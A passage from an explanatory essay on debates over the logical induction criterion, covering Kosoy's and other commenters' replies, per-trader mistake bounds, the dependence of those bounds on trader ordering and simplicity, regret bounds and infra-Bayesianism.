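The critic imagines changing the standard algorithm so that it stops adding traders after some enormous number. The result would no longer be a logical inductor, so the theorems would no longer apply, but nobody alive would ever see its prices differ from the original's. The critic also compares two ways to find where a function equals zero. Newton's method usually approaches the answer quickly from a good starting point. Trying all the fractions in an arbitrary order also gets as close as we like eventually,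 but nobody would want to use that method.

Kosoy replies in the same discussion that a shortened list still protects against every trader on it. For example, one trader is enough to bring the prices of a given sequence of theorems within a given margin of 1. The critic answers that almost all of the infinitely many guarantees would be lost. Kosoy is right that the useful guarantees remain, but her reply also supports the critic's main point, because these guarantees come from the particular traders on the list, and the criterion doesn't determine which traders come early.

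Another commenter thinks logical induction is in a worse position than most asymptotic results. A slow algorithm, such as one whose running time grows like n¹², gives people a reason to look for a faster one. The commenter sees little hope of a comparable improvement here, because there is no computable convergence date for theorems. This goes too far, because the result leaves open whether narrower families, such as claims about digits of pi, have useful convergence dates.

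### Whether a mistake bound answers Salmon

No logical inductor can guarantee a day after which no trader can increase its money by more than a small percentage. A reply in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* explains that this is because a trader's program can contain answers that are hard to compute. If an inductor assigns equal probability to all 1,000 possible values of three distant digits of pi, a share that pays $1 if a given value is correct costs about a tenth of a cent, and a trader with the right answer stored can multiply its money by 1,000. The reply instead proposes a separate limit for each trader that depends on the trader's initial wealth, which gives a mistake bound but not a date after which gains stay small.

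We can calculate such a limit from the standard construction. The combined trader contains a copy of each trader on the list for every budget of 1, 2, 3, … dollars, and no copy can lose more than its budget. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾, so the copy with one dollar has a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. The combined trader always gains less than a dollar, and the weighted losses of all the other copies total at most two dollars. With a budget of one dollar, the kth trader therefore gains at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars.

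Suppose this trader bets on a sequence of theorems. When the next one costs less than 90 cents, it buys as many shares as it has dollars, and it reduces its order to nothing as the price rises from 90 to 95 cents. It waits for each bet to settle before making another. Each purchase below 90 cents increases its wealth by at least 10%. If the trader is twentieth on the list, it can make at most 164 such purchases. This count leaves out pricing mistakes before day 20, when the trader joins the market, and those that occur while it waits for a bet to settle.

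This bound excludes many of the rival methods that a guarantee about the limit allows. If theorems are proved quickly, a reasoner that assigns them all probability zero for a million days violates the bound within the first year. Someone who will make thousands of small, similar decisions can therefore use the bound to choose between methods. But two methods that satisfy it can still lead to opposite choices in a single decision on one day, so Salmon's problem remains for that decision.

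The limit also depends on the order of the list. If the same trader is millionth, the limit rises from 164 mistakes to about 7.3 million, and the trader doesn't join the market until day 1,000,000. Every efficiently computable trader has some finite limit in each version of the algorithm, but no single limit covers all versions.

Kosoy suggests ordering traders by the length of their programs, and the reply that proposes separate limits suggests setting initial wealth by complexity. If a trader's weight halves with each extra bit, and the algorithm admits all programs of up to n bits by day n, a trader with a 20-bit program also has a limit of 164. This is close to the 131 mistakes of Solomonoff's predictor for a 20-bit hypothesis, so the analogy with Solomonoff fits this version better than the criterion alone.

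Simplicity still doesn't single out one inductor, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a trader's program is 1,000 bits longer in another language, its limit rises by about 7,300 mistakes. Kosoy says she doesn't know whether different languages would produce similar inductors.

Simple traders are also useful only if simple patterns are common in the questions we ask. The critic contrasts this with *structural risk minimization*, a statistical method that considers increasingly complex classes of hypotheses. In that method, the bound on the error depends directly on complexity, which gives a mathematical reason to begin with simple classes. Kosoy replies that its order also reflects prior expectations. When we fit a polynomial to data, it makes sense to start with low degrees because we expect most real functions to be smooth.

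### Regret bounds as a standard

Kosoy agrees with the critic that the absence of unlimited profits is a weak property. She defends the result as a first step that was hard to prove, and notes that the classic theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on merging of opinions doesn't give convergence rates either. She also argues that convergence can't be equally fast for all patterns, because if two models make the same predictions until very late, nobody can tell them apart before then.

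Kosoy's own research programme aims for regret bounds. At every date, a regret bound limits how far a learner can fall behind a benchmark such as the best fixed choice in hindsight, whereas convergence alone sets no limit at any given date. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, performance guarantees in general environments were the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning with incomplete models.

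*New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* describes an algorithm that forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then balances using those beliefs against exploring. The algorithm has upper bounds on its regret, though they are not quite as tight as those in the corresponding classical theory. This is evidence that the construction behind logical inductors is useful for proving finite bounds, even though the logical induction criterion doesn't provide them.

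A learner with a regret bound may still be unable to calculate when its average regret will be small, because the bound can include a constant that the learner doesn't know. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible* proves that a learner can eventually succeed exactly when its hypotheses form a countable union of classes that are each learnable online. For such hypotheses, the regret at every time T is at most of order √T, up to smaller factors, even if none of them is exactly right. For other classes, the average regret may shrink arbitrarily slowly. The √T bound is non-uniform, meaning that it depends on the hypothesis we use for comparison. If total regret is at most 10√T, the average is at most 0.01 after a million rounds. If the constant is 10,000 instead of 10, guaranteeing the same average takes a trillion rounds.

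Regret bounds also require that answers arrive, because unlimited delay can make low regret impossible, as the earlier coin example showed. Where answers arrive regularly, regret bounds are the better standard because they limit losses at each date. For conjectures that may never be settled, it is unclear what regret bound one could ask for, and a limit theorem may be the only guarantee available.

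### Reasoners that the limit rules out

We can use a limit theorem to rule out some reasoners by reading their code. For example, a program that always prices the hard digits of pi at 30 cents isn't a logical inductor. But no record of past prices can rule out a reasoner, as we saw with the ruined prices on day 23. We can therefore use the criterion to find permanent faults in a design, but not to judge whether a reasoner has performed well enough so far.

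IAFF User 240 accepts that the criterion might be useful as a sanity check, but worries that it may exclude the wrong reasoners. A program with a short, well-chosen list of traders fails the criterion because it never adds the rest, while a program that spends its first million days on copies of one useless trader can satisfy it. We would rather have the first program for any decision within those million days.

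### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept all the theorems. They disagree partly about whether a standard of rationality must guide action on a given day. Consistency is a familiar standard that doesn't, because we can be consistent and still be mistaken about everything outside logic. Someone who wants to know what good reasoning has in common across all questions can value the logical induction criterion in the same way, because so many properties follow from it. The critic wants a theory that explains why some bounded reasoners do well in the time they have, and thinks the criterion describes the problem at the wrong level of detail if most of that explanation comes from the order of the traders.

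They also disagree about whether results about ideal reasoners carry over to practical approximations. Kosoy gives neural networks as an example of a successful approximation. Statistical learning theory guarantees that, given enough data, a network that fits its training data as well as possible will predict well. Finding that best fit is computationally hard, so people use gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps. Kosoy says that nobody knows why this works. The example shows that a practical method can succeed where the ideal one is infeasible, but the ideal theory doesn't explain that success.

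The reply that proposed separate limits for each trader expresses more doubt about logical inductors. Its author uses logical induction in research meant to be relevant to practical algorithms, but thinks practical algorithms are unlikely to look much like inductors. One reason is that it is very hard to find prices at which the traders' orders balance if we know only that the orders vary continuously with the prices.

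Garrabrant and colleagues propose choosing a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, using gradient descent to find nearly stable prices, and checking whether those prices respect logical patterns. They say this remains to be tested. A good result would support their method of combining traders, but it couldn't show that satisfying the criterion matters. A version that stopped adding traders after the experiment would have produced the same prices without satisfying the criterion.
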